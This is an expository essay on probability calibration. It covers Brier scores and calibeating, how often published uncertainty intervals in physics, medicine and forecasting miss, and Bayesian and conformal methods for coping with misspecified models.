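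A forecaster can fake calibration but not a low Brier score. On a series of fair coin tosses, an expert who knew the results in advance would score 0, while an ignorant forecaster's expected score would be at least 0.25, however they randomised their forecasts.

### Why rewarding calibration alone backfires

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued against using calibration to compare forecasters. In the long run, with feedback, calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another, because every coherent forecaster is already sure of being calibrated. In the short run it is worse, because it rewards forecasters for stating probabilities they don't believe.

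Suppose a forecaster expects rain with probability 90% on five of the next ten days and 10% on the other five, and regards the days as independent. Reporting these probabilities gives an expected calibration score of 0.018, where lower is better. Saying 50% every day gives 0.009, because the observed share of rainy days varies less over ten days than over five. The forecaster therefore halves the expected score by discarding useful information. Both scores shrink as the record gets longer, but the score for the honest forecasts remains twice as large. The expected Brier score, where lower is also better, is 0.09 for the honest forecasts and 0.25 for the constant 50%.

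The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of someone who believes an event has a 60% chance. Reporting 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.24, and exaggerating to 65% raises it to 0.2425.

Recent work on error rates strengthens Seidenfeld's argument. Suppose the weather is a fair coin and the forecaster knows it. If she honestly says 50% every day, the excess or shortage of rainy days grows like √T over T days. Ji and Gu credit Qiao and Zheng (2024) with showing that a forecaster can do far better by moving forecasts slightly away from 50% to offset past errors. If nearby forecasts count as nearly the same, the error grows only like a power of log T. So a forecaster who knows and reports the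 true probability gets a worse calibration record than one who makes these adjustments.

### Calibeating

A bad calibration score is easy to correct afterwards. If it rained on 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, replacing every 70% with 40% removes that error and leaves the refinement score unchanged. But nobody knows the 40% until the record is complete. Foster and Hart asked whether someone could make the same improvement day by day, which they call "calibeating".

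Foster and Hart's simplest method takes the forecaster's number for tomorrow and announces the share of earlier days with that number on which it rained. If the forecaster says 75% and 25% on alternate days, and it rains on every 75% day and never on a 25% day, the method announces 100% and 0% from the third day on. They proved that in the long run the method's Brier score is no higher than the original forecaster's refinement score, so it removes the whole calibration penalty. This holds for any weather and any forecasts, as long as the forecaster chooses from a limited list of numbers.

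The guarantee takes time to become useful. Suppose the invented forecaster's observed shares are the true chances of rain and the days are independent. Over 650 days, errors in the early averages would slightly outweigh the possible gain of 0.007. Over 6,500 days, the method would achieve about four fifths of that gain.

Dawid's objection to recalibration doesn't apply to an outsider who uses this method, because the outsider isn't trying to express a coherent set of beliefs. However, the new forecasts needn't be calibrated, so somebody else could calibeat them. Foster and Hart also give a randomised method that both calibeats and is calibrated. They extend it to several forecasters at once, and the extended method beats each by at least that forecaster's calibration score.

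These results use squared errors, but a forecaster with a lower squared error can be less useful to someone who acts on the forecasts. Suppose it rains on half of all days and two forecasters are both calibrated. The first says 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest, which gives a Brier score (average squared error) of 0.16. The second says 0% on a fifth of the days, 100% on another fifth and 50% on the remainder, and scores 0.15. If carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting wet is a loss of 2, a person should carry one when the chance of rain is above 50%. That person loses 0.7 per day on average by following the first forecaster and 0.8 by following the second.

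Foster and Hart (2026) found in *Proper Calibeating* that calibration doesn't have this problem, because if the squared calibration errors tend to zero, so do the calibration errors under every bounded proper scoring rule. Calibeating doesn't carry over in the same way, because one forecaster can have better refinement than another under one rule and worse under a different rule, as in the umbrella example. Grouping days by both the original forecast and the new one, instead of by the original forecast alone, fixes this. The simple method of announcing past averages still works for scoring rules that change smoothly with the forecast, but it can fail for rules that jump, as the umbrella costs do at 50%.

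### What is left of calibration as a common standard?

Foster and Hart's 2026 paper also gives the best reason for wanting calibrated forecasts. Suppose someone treats each forecast as correct and chooses the best action for it. The calibration score, calculated using that person's own measure of loss, equals their regret, which is how much lower their losses would have been if they had replaced each forecast with the actual frequency of the event when that forecast was given. Calibrated forecasts leave no one with this kind of regret, however they measure their losses.

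If people use the invented forecaster to decide whether to carry an umbrella, and carrying it is a loss of 3 while getting wet is a loss of 20, they should carry it when the chance of rain is above 15%. They would leave it at home on the 10% days, when it actually rained 20% of the time, and lose 3.31 per day on average. With a constant forecast of 43%, they would always carry it and lose only 3. If the losses are 1 and 4 instead, the threshold is 25%, so leaving the umbrella at home on the 10% days is the right decision. The miscalibrated forecaster's followers then lose 0.94 per day on average, compared with 1 under the constant forecast. So calibration protects people from being misled, and refinement determines how much the forecasts can help them.

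Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet a strict enough calibration criterion must eventually agree. If one forecaster gave a clearly higher chance of rain than the other on infinitely many days, a critic could pick out those days, and the share with rain couldn't match both forecasts. Dawid proposed treating the agreed values as objective probabilities for that particular sequence of outcomes, without requiring repeated trials of the same event. This offers frequentists and Bayesians a shared meaning for the probability of a single event, such as rain on a particular Tuesday.

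It also weakens the complaint about ignorant forecasters. If the true chances of rain follow a rule that a computer could calculate, someone who passes every computable check must eventually forecast close to those chances, by the same reasoning. But this may take longer than any real record lasts, and Sandroni's theorem applies to every test with a deadline. The agreed values also depend on the information forecasters use. Someone with satellite pictures and someone with only yesterday's weather can each be calibrated on every test that their own information allows, yet give different chances of rain for the same day.

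The Brier score can rank these two forecasters, and it is also connected to coherence. Predd and colleagues prove that, under any proper scoring rule, for every incoherent forecast some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens, and that no forecast beats a coherent one in this way. If the incoherent prices of 0.3 for a home win, 0.3 for an away win and 0.5 for either are treated as forecasts, changing them to 0.267, 0.267 and 0.533 lowers the sum of the squared errors by 0.0033 whether the match ends in a home win, an away win or a draw. This comparison requires only the match result, with no opponent or bet.

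No single accuracy score, though, counts as good in every case. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect on a fair coin, but it is poor for forecasting rain that falls every other day. A tester can't tell from the score alone which case applies. With only one forecaster's record, a tester can still check calibration by comparing the stated probabilities with the observed frequencies. Over a long record, a large gap between them is good evidence that the stated probabilities were wrong, but a small gap is weak evidence that the forecaster knew anything.

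## How often are stated uncertainties right in practice?

Researchers can check published error bars against later measurements or known answers. In most of these checks, the intervals miss too often. The causes vary by field, and many have nothing to do with the choice between Bayesian and frequentist methods.

### Measurements in physics and medicine

In 1912 Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with drops of oil. Fifteen years later, physicists found that his result was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002) describes this case and a more puzzling one, a parameter that measures how far nature violates a symmetry called CP. The six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably well. More accurate measurements since then differ from the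 earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has found the mistake.

To measure how common such cases are, Henrion and Fischhoff introduced a "Surprise Index" in 1986, defined as the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old result. If the old error bars were right and the new results exact, the share would be 2%. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report an index of about 10% to 40% for physical measurements.

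The 2% standard is slightly too strict, because new measurements have errors too. If the old and new measurements were equally precise and perfectly calibrated, they would differ by this much about 10% of the time. If the new one were twice as precise, they would do so 4% of the time. So an observed rate of 10% could be a mild problem or none, but 40% is a serious one.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medical trials, nuclear and particle physics, and exercises in which many laboratories measure the same thing. To allow for the errors in both measurements, Bailey divided the difference between each pair of measurements of the same quantity by their combined uncertainty, √(u₁² + u₂²), where u₁ and u₂ are the reported standard deviations. For example, results of 3 ± 1 and 6 ± 1 differ by 3/√2, or about 2.1 combined uncertainties. The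 table also includes a small set of physical constants, such as the speed of light and Newton's gravitational constant.

| Field | Measurements | Pairs differing by more than 2 | Pairs differing by more than 5 | Limit that holds 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory comparisons | 14,097 | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Physical constants | 320 | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Medicine | 5,580 | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
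| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 8,469 | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Expected from normal errors | | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

To make 95% of pairs agree at the usual limit, nuclear physicists would have to double their error bars, and the laboratories would have to more than quadruple theirs. Doubling every error bar would be a poor remedy, though. If particle physicists had understated every uncertainty by a factor of 1.42, that would account for the 16% of pairs that differ by more than 2, but only about 0.04% would differ by more than 5. The actual share is over fifty times larger because most of the error bars are about the right size and a few are far too small.

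Some of the worst cases have known explanations. In one comparison of radioactivity in water, a laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 when the true value was about 31. In 1996 Germany's national measurement institute published a value for the gravitational constant that was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the error to a wrong assumption about part of the apparatus. At its American counterpart, a ring that held samples in position had been slipping slowly for 35 years, which spoiled several measurements of nuclear half-lives.

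Selective publication can't explain the pattern. The laboratories in the comparison exercises didn't know the expected value or each other's results, yet their disagreements were the largest. Bailey adds that if errors were normal, scientists would have to suppress millions of studies for each false five-standard-deviation result they published. Researchers' expectations probably make the physics record look better than it is. Physics measurements published close together in time agree more often than those published far apart, as with the CP parameter before 1973. Several measurements can also agree and all be wrong, so Bailey regards these rates of disagreement as lower bounds.

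Medicine is a partial exception, because a treatment's effect may differ between groups of patients. The largest inconsistency among the medical results concerns fever after two kinds of whooping cough vaccine, where the trials studied different populations and defined fever-like reactions differently. Each trial's interval may be right for its own patients. If so, the mistake is using a model that is too narrow because it assumes a single effect for everyone.

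Bailey also looked at a project that repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the 87 pairs of original and repeat results that allowed the calculation, 31% differed by more than 2 combined uncertainties and 2.3% by more than 5. Bailey argues that selection acting on normally distributed errors cannot produce this combination, but the argument depends on the 2.3%, which is only two pairs.

### Drugs that don't cause the outcome

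Studies of health records give a cleaner test because researchers can examine pairs of drugs and outcomes with no causal link, called negative controls. In *Interpreting observational studies* (2014), Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues took the designs of two published studies, one on a tuberculosis drug and liver injury and one on antidepressants and stomach bleeding, and applied them to dozens of drugs that nobody believes cause those outcomes.

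If the 95% intervals were right, about 5% of these harmless drugs would show a statistically significant effect, meaning that the interval excludes "no effect". A design that compared groups of patients on different drugs gave significant results for 17 of 34 drugs. A case-control design, which compares people who had a bleed with similar people who didn't, gave significant results for 33 of 46. A design that compared the same patients' time on and off the drug also gave significant results for 33 of 46, though not the same 33. The standard interval allows only for chance, but people who take a drug also differ from those who don't, often because of the illness that led to the prescription.

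Selective reporting is a second problem in the published literature. Among 4,970 observational studies of medical treatments, Schuemie and colleagues found that 82% to 83% of the results in the abstracts were significant. *Towards Honest Evidence from Observational Studies* (Hripcsak, Madigan and colleagues, 2019) gives 85% for a larger collection of 29,982 estimates. Selection surely explains some of this, but it is hard to say how much. Bias alone produced significant results for 50% to 72% of the harmless drugs, so the literature might be full of significant results even if everything were published. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* proposes comparing all the treatments for a condition on many outcomes at once, so that results can't be picked one at a time.

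Four years later, Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues measured coverage directly in *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* (2018). They repeated four published studies and ran each design on about 50 negative controls. One was ingrowing toenails, which neither blood thinner in the first two studies causes. They also made positive controls by adding simulated cases among patients on the drug until the risk was 1.5, 2 or 4 times as high. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true relative risk, before and after a correction.

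| Design | No effect, before | No effect, after | Fourfold risk, before | Fourfold risk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of patients, no adjustment | 47% | 98% | 22% | 98% |
| Two groups, matched on their records | 88% | 94% | 84% | 96% |
| Case-control | 30% | 96% | 6% | 91% |
| Same patients on and off the drug | 60% | 92% | 38% | 94% |

The correction, called empirical calibration, treats the bias in each study as a random draw. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate for control i is

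$$\hat\theta_i = \theta_i + \beta_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where θᵢ is the true effect, βᵢ the bias and εᵢ the chance error, whose size the ordinary standard error gives. The true effects of the controls are known, so the analyst can estimate the average and spread of the biases, and then shift and widen the interval for the drug of interest to match. For the case-control design, the typical bias multiplied the apparent risk by about 1.4. The original case-control study had reported that antidepressants raise the odds of bleeding 2.38 times, with an interval from 2.08 to 2.72. If it had the same biases as the repeat, the corrected estimate would be about 1.8, with an interval from about 1.2 to 2.6.

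More data make uncorrected intervals less likely to contain the truth. Suppose the biases are those of the case-control design, the drug is harmless, and the interval runs from the estimate divided by 2.7 to the estimate multiplied by 2.7. It then contains the truth 89% of the time. With six times as many patients, the factor shrinks to 1.5 and coverage falls to 60%. With fifty times as many, the factor is 1.15 and coverage is 17%. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees better intervals with more data only when the model is correct. Here the bias stays the same as the interval narrows around the wrong value.

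Empirical calibration requires that the bias for the drug of interest resemble the biases of the controls. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* defines this strictly as a shared causal structure. Schuemie and colleagues say the biases need only come from the same distribution. They checked this by leaving out each control in turn and correcting it with the others, and coverage stayed close to the stated rate. This is good evidence that the correction works for the controls, but the drug of interest is usually one that somebody already suspects, so its bias could be unusual. The artificial positive controls are also too easy a test, because the simulated cases reproduce only the differences between patients that appear in the records.

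### After a significant result

Randomised trials avoid most of this bias because chance decides who gets the treatment, but they can still mislead a reader who pays attention only to some of them. In *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) used the main results of 23,551 trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. For each trial, z is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. It equals the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus chance error with variance 1. As in the blood-sugar clinic, subtracting 1 from the variance of the observed values leaves the variance of the true values. The z values needed a mixture of four bell curves, so the team subtracted 1 from the variance of each curve. They then simulated a million trials from the fitted distribution.

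The P value in the table is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. A value of 0.05 or less counts as significant. Exaggeration is the estimated effect divided by the true one.

| P value | Share of trials | 95% interval contains the true effect | Median exaggeration | Repeat trial also significant, same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
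| Above 0.05 | 71% | 97% | 1.2 | 13% |
| 0.05 or less | 29% | 89% | 1.3 | 60% |
| Between 0.01 and 0.05 | 10% | 90% | 1.6 | 37% |
| Between 0.001 and 0.005 | 4% | 87% | 1.35 | 58% |

The first two rows average to about 95%, as they should. For readers who look only at significant results, the intervals miss the true effect 11% of the time, more than twice the stated 5%. The error rate is higher still when the true effect is small compared with the standard error. The median trial has a 13% chance of a significant result, and when such a trial is significant, its interval contains the true effect only about 79% of the time. The figure for all significant results is higher, at 89%, because trials of strong treatments supply a large share of them.

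Nobody has checked these calculated percentages against the true effects, which remain unknown. They depend on the assumptions that the trials are unbiased and that small effects are more common than large ones. Missing trials could also distort the fitted distribution. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) analysed the same trials with a method that allows for selective publication, and its results fit with earlier findings of some, but limited, publication bias in the database. This method gave much wider intervals, partly because only 6,119 of the results remained in the analysis.

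A Bayesian with a flat prior reports the same intervals as the trial teams and so has the same problem, but one who uses the fitted distribution as the prior avoids it. If an estimate is 2.5 standard errors above zero, the P value is 0.012. The standard 95% interval runs from 0.54 to 4.46 standard errors and contains the true effect in about 88% of such trials. With the fitted prior, the posterior centres on about 1.7, and the 95% interval runs from just below 0 to 3.7. This interval contains the true effect in 95% of trials with this result, because intervals computed from the correct prior contain the true value at their stated rate for each possible data set.

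van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, proposed this interval and called the approach "something of a frequentist-Bayesian hybrid". They expected objections from both sides. A frequentist may not want to treat a trial as one draw from tens of thousands of unrelated ones, and a Bayesian may know a lot about this particular drug that the database average ignores. Trials with unusually large effects also pay for the better average, like the clinic's unusual patients. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) measured this cost for intervals of the same general kind. Of the versions under test, 60% had coverage above the stated 95% and 90% had at least 90% coverage, while the most extreme versions tended to do worst.

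*Understanding p-values* (2024) accepts two ways of interpreting a trial result, each based on a different kind of averaging. One assumes there is no effect, and the other averages over an estimated population of effects. A reader who chose a trial because its result was significant needs the second.

### Judgment and feedback

When people state uncertainties from judgment alone, their ranges tend to be too narrow. In 1969 Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa reported an experiment that asked people for ranges with a 50% chance of containing the true value. According to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the ranges contained the true value about a third of the time. Alpert and Raiffa warned against simply telling people to widen their ranges, because the errors varied so much between people and between questions. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report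 that 98% ranges typically miss the true value 20% to 45% of the time instead of 2%, and that experts make the same mistake as everyone else.

Energy forecasts were no better. In the 1980s the US Department of Energy published nearly 400 projections of 1990 energy demand, each with a lower and an upper value. If those values were one standard deviation from the forecast, the fitted distribution of errors puts almost half of the outcomes more than two standard deviations away, compared with an expected 5%. The department never stated the probability that demand would fall within a range, so the 5% partly reflects the analysts' own assumptions. The 1987 forecasts were generally closer than those from 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so the errors were just as large relative to the ranges.

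Weather forecasters are the classic exception. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed in 1977 that forecasts of the chance of rain and of daily high and low temperatures were well calibrated. Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute this to practice on many similar events and to rapid feedback. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred evenings learns the result within a day each time, while the energy forecasters had to wait years to check their forecasts for 1990.

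Evidence from other professions suggests that feedback helps but isn't the only factor. Doctors' estimates of their patients' chances of survival were reasonably well calibrated, although doctors don't routinely put numbers on them. Financial analysts, who also find out whether they were right, greatly overestimated how fast company earnings would grow. In Bailey's data, six leading national laboratories that regularly compare their measurements of standards such as mass and length had far fewer extreme disagreements than other laboratories, but they did no better on chemical analyses, such as measuring the amount of mercury in salmon.

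### Which causes affect both schools?

Bayesian and frequentist methods both rely on a model, and the model leaves out any measurement error that nobody thought of. The slipping ring and the misjudged apparatus would have made a credible interval as unreliable as a confidence interval.

An overconfident expert, whose 98% ranges miss 30% of the time, would damage a frequentist analysis as well as a Bayesian one. Bayesians use judgment to choose priors, and physicists use it to estimate the parts of an error bar that repeated readings can't reveal, such as the possible error in a theoretical correction. Bailey notes that the standard guide to measurement uncertainty allows for this, with one category for evaluations from observed frequencies and another for everything else.

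Selection separates Bayesian and frequentist methods most, though the difference depends on the prior. Picking out significant results makes the standard interval less reliable for anyone who uses it, including a Bayesian with a flat prior, but it doesn't harm a Bayesian whose prior matches the real spread of effects. If that prior comes from published results, however, and researchers have left disappointing ones unpublished, the prior will be wrong too.

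None of these studies directly compares Bayesian and frequentist methods on questions with known answers. Schuemie and colleagues tested standard intervals against corrected versions of them, and van Zwet and colleagues calculated their rates from a fitted distribution. For large health databases, though, it is easy to work out how an ordinary Bayesian analysis would perform. Suppose a harmless drug gets an estimated relative risk of 1.38, the typical bias of the case-control design, with a 95% interval from 1.20 to 1.58. A sceptical Bayesian, whose prior gives 95% probability to relative risks between one half and 2, gets an interval from 1.19 to 1.56. Both intervals exclude the true value of 1. To do better, the Bayesian would have to include the bias in the model and give it its own prior, most obviously one based on the negative controls.

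## What can be done when the model is wrong?

A Bayesian who knows about the bias in health records can add it to the model. Without that knowledge, collecting more data doesn't help. In the earlier example, the instrument's errors have a true standard deviation of 2 but the model fixes it at 1, so the 95% interval from one reading captures θ only 67% of the time. After n readings with average x̄, a flat prior gives the interval x̄ ± 1.96/√n. The true standard deviation of x̄, 2/√n, shrinks at the same rate, so coverage is still 67% after a million readings. If the true standard deviation of the errors were ½, coverage would be 99.99%.

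Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, use this example to illustrate a general result about misspecified models, meaning models that do not contain the distribution that produced the data. Under conditions much like those of the ordinary theorem, the posterior still approaches a bell curve around the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂. But θ̂ now approaches θ*, the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the true one. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the true distribution of the log of the true density divided by the model's density. The width of the posterior also goes wrong. For one parameter,

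$$\text{posterior variance} \approx \frac{1}{nV}, \qquad \text{actual variance of } \hat\theta \approx \frac{S}{nV^2}$$

Here V measures how sharply the average log-likelihood curves at θ*, and S is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope for one observation. When the model is correct, both equal the Fisher information, so the two variances agree. In the example, V is 1 and S is 4. Statisticians call the variance on the right the sandwich variance, because with several parameters the matrix S sits between two copies of the inverse of V.

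A sandwich interval has the right width for θ*, but θ* may not be the quantity the analyst wants to estimate. Suppose the errors do have standard deviation 1, but a fault makes one reading in twenty come out 10 units too high. Then θ* is θ + 0.5. With 1,000 readings, the sandwich interval extends about 0.15 on either side of the average and practically never contains θ.

### When easy data mislead Bayes' theorem

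The model can also be wrong in a way that looks harmless. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated pairs of X and Y, tossing a fair coin for each pair. On heads, X fell anywhere between −1 and 1 and Y was random noise around zero. On tails, X and Y were both exactly zero. The best prediction of Y is therefore zero at every X. Their Bayesian model included polynomials up to degree 50, with a prior that favoured simple ones, and wrongly assumed that Y was equally noisy at every X.

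The flat line at zero was one of the curves and had substantial prior probability. Yet after 100 pairs, the average curve under the posterior wiggled enough to predict badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen left out the pairs at (0, 0), the same analysis did very well. So the bad predictions were caused by the points lying exactly on the right line, which they call "in-liers".

No single curve with constant noise can reproduce data that are exact at X = 0 and noisy elsewhere, but a mixture of complicated curves can come close. If the curves all pass near zero at X = 0 and spread out elsewhere, their combined prediction is precise only at X = 0. This mixture gives the data a higher probability than the flat line does, so Bayes' theorem favours it. The mixture gives good probabilities for the next Y but a bad estimate of the curve.

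In their main experiments there were 50 or 100 possible predictors, of which four mattered. With the correct noise model, Bayesian analysis did equally well with 50 and with 100. With in-liers, it chose models that were too complicated and underestimated its prediction errors. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and needed more data with 100 predictors than with 50. They acknowledge that the example was "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this. Standard non-Bayesian ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation, also had serious problems on these data.

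### Checking the model with frequencies

George Box proposed using Bayesian methods for estimation and frequentist methods for criticizing the model. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, started from p(x) and p(θ | x), the two factors also used to prove average coverage. The posterior p(θ | x) is used to estimate θ if the model is right. The predictive distribution p(x) shows how surprising the data are under the model, prior included. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, argued that analysts should use the posterior only after a check against the predictive distribution has failed to discredit the model. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, added that Bayesian inference cannot do the essential part of this criticism because it conditions on the data that occurred.

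For example, suppose θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors have the same distribution. The predictive distribution for a reading then has mean 0 and variance 2, so a reading of 3 or more has a probability of 1.7%. A reading of 3 therefore casts some doubt on the prior or the error model, but doesn't show which. The check also requires a proper prior, since a flat one gives no predictive distribution.

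Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argued that Bayesians should keep frequency calculations in their tool-kit. The best known of these is the posterior predictive check:

1. Draw a value of θ from the posterior.
2. Simulate a data set of the same size as the real one from the model with that θ.
3. Calculate some summary of the simulated data, such as the largest value.
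4. Repeat many times, and find the share of simulated data sets whose summary exceeds that of the real data.

A share close to 0 or 1 means the model rarely produces data like the real data. If the instrument's errors are twice as large as assumed, 100 readings will have a standard deviation of about 2, while nearly all the simulated standard deviations will be between 0.8 and 1.2, so the fault is obvious. Checking the average would not reveal the fault. The flat-prior posterior centres on the observed average, so half of the simulated averages exceed it whatever is wrong with the model.

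Critics call this using the data twice. In the example with a prior, a reading of 3 moves the posterior mean to 1.5, and the chance of a simulated reading above 3 is then 11%, compared with 1.7% in Box's check. In the exchange at *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), Andrew Gelman replied that a weak check only shows that the model fits the feature being checked almost automatically. That is a fair answer when the check finds a misfit, because using the data twice mostly hides faults and rarely produces false ones. It does not make a result of 11% reassuring, since that might mean that the model is fine or that the data have pulled the prediction towards themselves.

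Even a good check misses faults in small samples. With five readings, testing the spread at the 5% level catches the doubled errors about two times in three, and with 20 readings about 99% of the time. When the test misses them, the analyst uses the faulty interval, whose coverage is still 67% because the average and the spread of normal readings are independent.

A failed check often suggests a better model. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) describes a model of American voters in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the fitted curves against survey averages showed that this was wrong, and the next model showed a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. In another study, Gelman and a colleague assumed that redrawing electoral districts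 shifted the advantage between the parties by a constant amount. A plot contradicted this, and the revised model showed that redrawing mainly reduced partisan bias, whichever party it favored.

*Calibrated Bayes* (Little, 2006) gives this combination its name and holds that inference within a model should be Bayesian, while assessment of the model can and should use frequentist ideas. *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* goes further and recommends testing Bayesian procedures in more general situations than the model allows. For x̄ ± 1.96/√n, that would mean simulating readings with standard deviations other than 1, which would expose the problem before any real data arrived. Neither kind of check guarantees a coverage rate for the final interval. Both protect analysts against the faults they thought to look for, and both take time and judgment.

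### Giving the data less weight

Sometimes nobody has a better model. An analyst can then temper the posterior, which means raising the likelihood to a power w, often called the learning rate:

$$p_w(\theta \mid x) \propto p(\theta)\,p(x \mid \theta)^w$$

Each observation then counts as w observations. With w = ¼, the interval for the instrument doubles in width and its coverage becomes 95%. For one parameter, the right value of w in large samples is V/S. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews a justification that does not assume a true model. The ordinary posterior minimises the sum of two penalties, one for fitting the data badly and one for departing from the prior, and the learning rate changes their relative weight.

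Since V and S depend on the true distribution, analysts have to estimate w. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a formula for the w that brings the tempered posterior as close as possible to a normal distribution with the sandwich variance. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) directly targets correct coverage of θ*, using reweighted versions of the observed data in place of new samples.

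Grünwald and van Ommen instead choose w by prediction, with a method called SafeBayes. For each candidate w from 1 down to 1/256, they predict each data point using the tempered posterior from the earlier points, then keep the w with the smallest total loss. The loss is the average penalty for predicting with a single parameter value drawn from the posterior. Scoring the whole mixture would favor posteriors that imitate uneven noise, which is what caused the trouble. SafeBayes picked a w of about 0.4 for the 100 polynomial points and predicted very well. It did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the model was right. An earlier theorem guarantees, under fairly strict conditions, that an averaged version of its posterior concentrates on the best distribution in the model, but the theorem gives no coverage rate. The method also requires computing a new posterior for every data point at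 every w.

One learning rate generally cannot correct the intervals for several parameters. Suppose a model assumes that two instruments both have errors of standard deviation 1, but the true values are 2 and 1. Setting w to ¼ corrects the first interval but makes the second twice as wide as it should be. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) notes that a single rate works only if the matrices S and V are proportional, and instead shifts and stretches posterior draws until their spread is right for every parameter. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) varied a calibrated rate from a quarter of its value to four times its value. Small rates gave cautious intervals, and large ones gave coverage far too low. The parameter for the interaction between two variables was the most sensitive to the rate.

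Tempering also has a limit. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) finds that the usual bell-curve approximation for the posterior mean breaks down when w is about 1/√n. At that point n observations count as only √n, so the prior shifts the estimate about as much as chance does.

At best, tempering gives approximate coverage of θ*. In the example with one faulty reading in twenty, it produces a wider interval around θ + 0.5. Jewson describes replacing the log-likelihood with a measure of misfit that is less sensitive to extreme values. If the analyst uses the absolute distance between θ and each reading, the inference is about the median, which the fault moves by only 0.07. This approach loses some precision if the original model was right. The analyst must also still choose a learning rate, because a general measure of misfit has no natural scale.

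Nachman and Thaler (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Likelihood*, object to any interval that keeps shrinking around a wrong value. They divide the log-likelihood ratio by a measure of how badly the best-fitting version of the model fits. If the misfit for 10,000 particle collisions is 25 times what chance would explain, the interval becomes five times as wide, as if there were only 400 collisions. With 100,000 collisions the misfit is about 250 times what chance would explain, so the effective number is still about 400 and the interval stops shrinking. This is a useful sign that the model has reached its limit, but the width depends on how badly the model fits the shape of the data, which may have little to do with the error in the parameter. For example, if a fault raises every reading by the same amount, the model fits as well as before and the interval is no wider.

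### Conformal prediction

Predictions are easier to protect from a wrong model than parameters are, because past prediction errors can be measured. Conformal prediction, which Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 1998, relies on ranks, as simulation-based calibration does. Suppose 39 readings have been taken and a 40th will follow. If all 40 are exchangeable, the last has a 2/40 chance of being the smallest or the largest, so it falls within the range of the first 39 95% of the time, whatever the distribution of the readings.

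To use a model in this way, an analyst scores each data point by how well it conforms to the rest. For a candidate value y of the next observation, the "full" version of the method goes as follows:

1. Add y to the n observed points and fit the model to all n + 1.
2. Calculate the conformity score of every point, including y.
3. Find the share of the n + 1 scores that are no higher than the score of y.
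4. Keep y in the prediction set if this share is more than 5%.

The true next value, when added, is just one of n + 1 exchangeable points, so it fails step 4 at most 5% of the time. Hence

$$P(Y_{n+1} \in C) \ge 0.95$$

for any sample size and any exchangeable data, however bad the model. The data serve both to fit the model and to rank the scores, but this does no harm because the fit treats all n + 1 points alike. As Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, point out, the guarantee fails if the analyst first tunes some setting on the n old points alone.

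Fong and Holmes use the Bayesian predictive density as the score, following earlier suggestions. Step 1 might require 100 new fits for a grid of 100 candidate values. They avoid these by keeping the original posterior draws and weighting each by the probability it gives to the candidate. In the example of the instrument whose errors are twice as large as assumed, the score depends only on a reading's distance from the average, so it ranks readings correctly even though the assumed spread is wrong. With many readings, the conformal interval extends about 3.9 on either side of the average, compared with 1.96 for the model's own predictive interval.

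The table shows how well the repairs work with 100 readings when the model assumes errors of standard deviation 1. Each entry is the percentage of 95% intervals that contain θ or the next reading. The widened interval uses the estimated sandwich variance.

| Fault | Standard interval for θ | Widened interval for θ | Model's interval for next reading | Conformal interval for next reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
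| Errors twice as large | 67% | 95% | 67% | 95% |
| One reading in twenty 10 too high | 10% | 43% | 87% | 95% |
| Every reading 0.5 too high | 0.1% | 0.1% | 95% | 95% |

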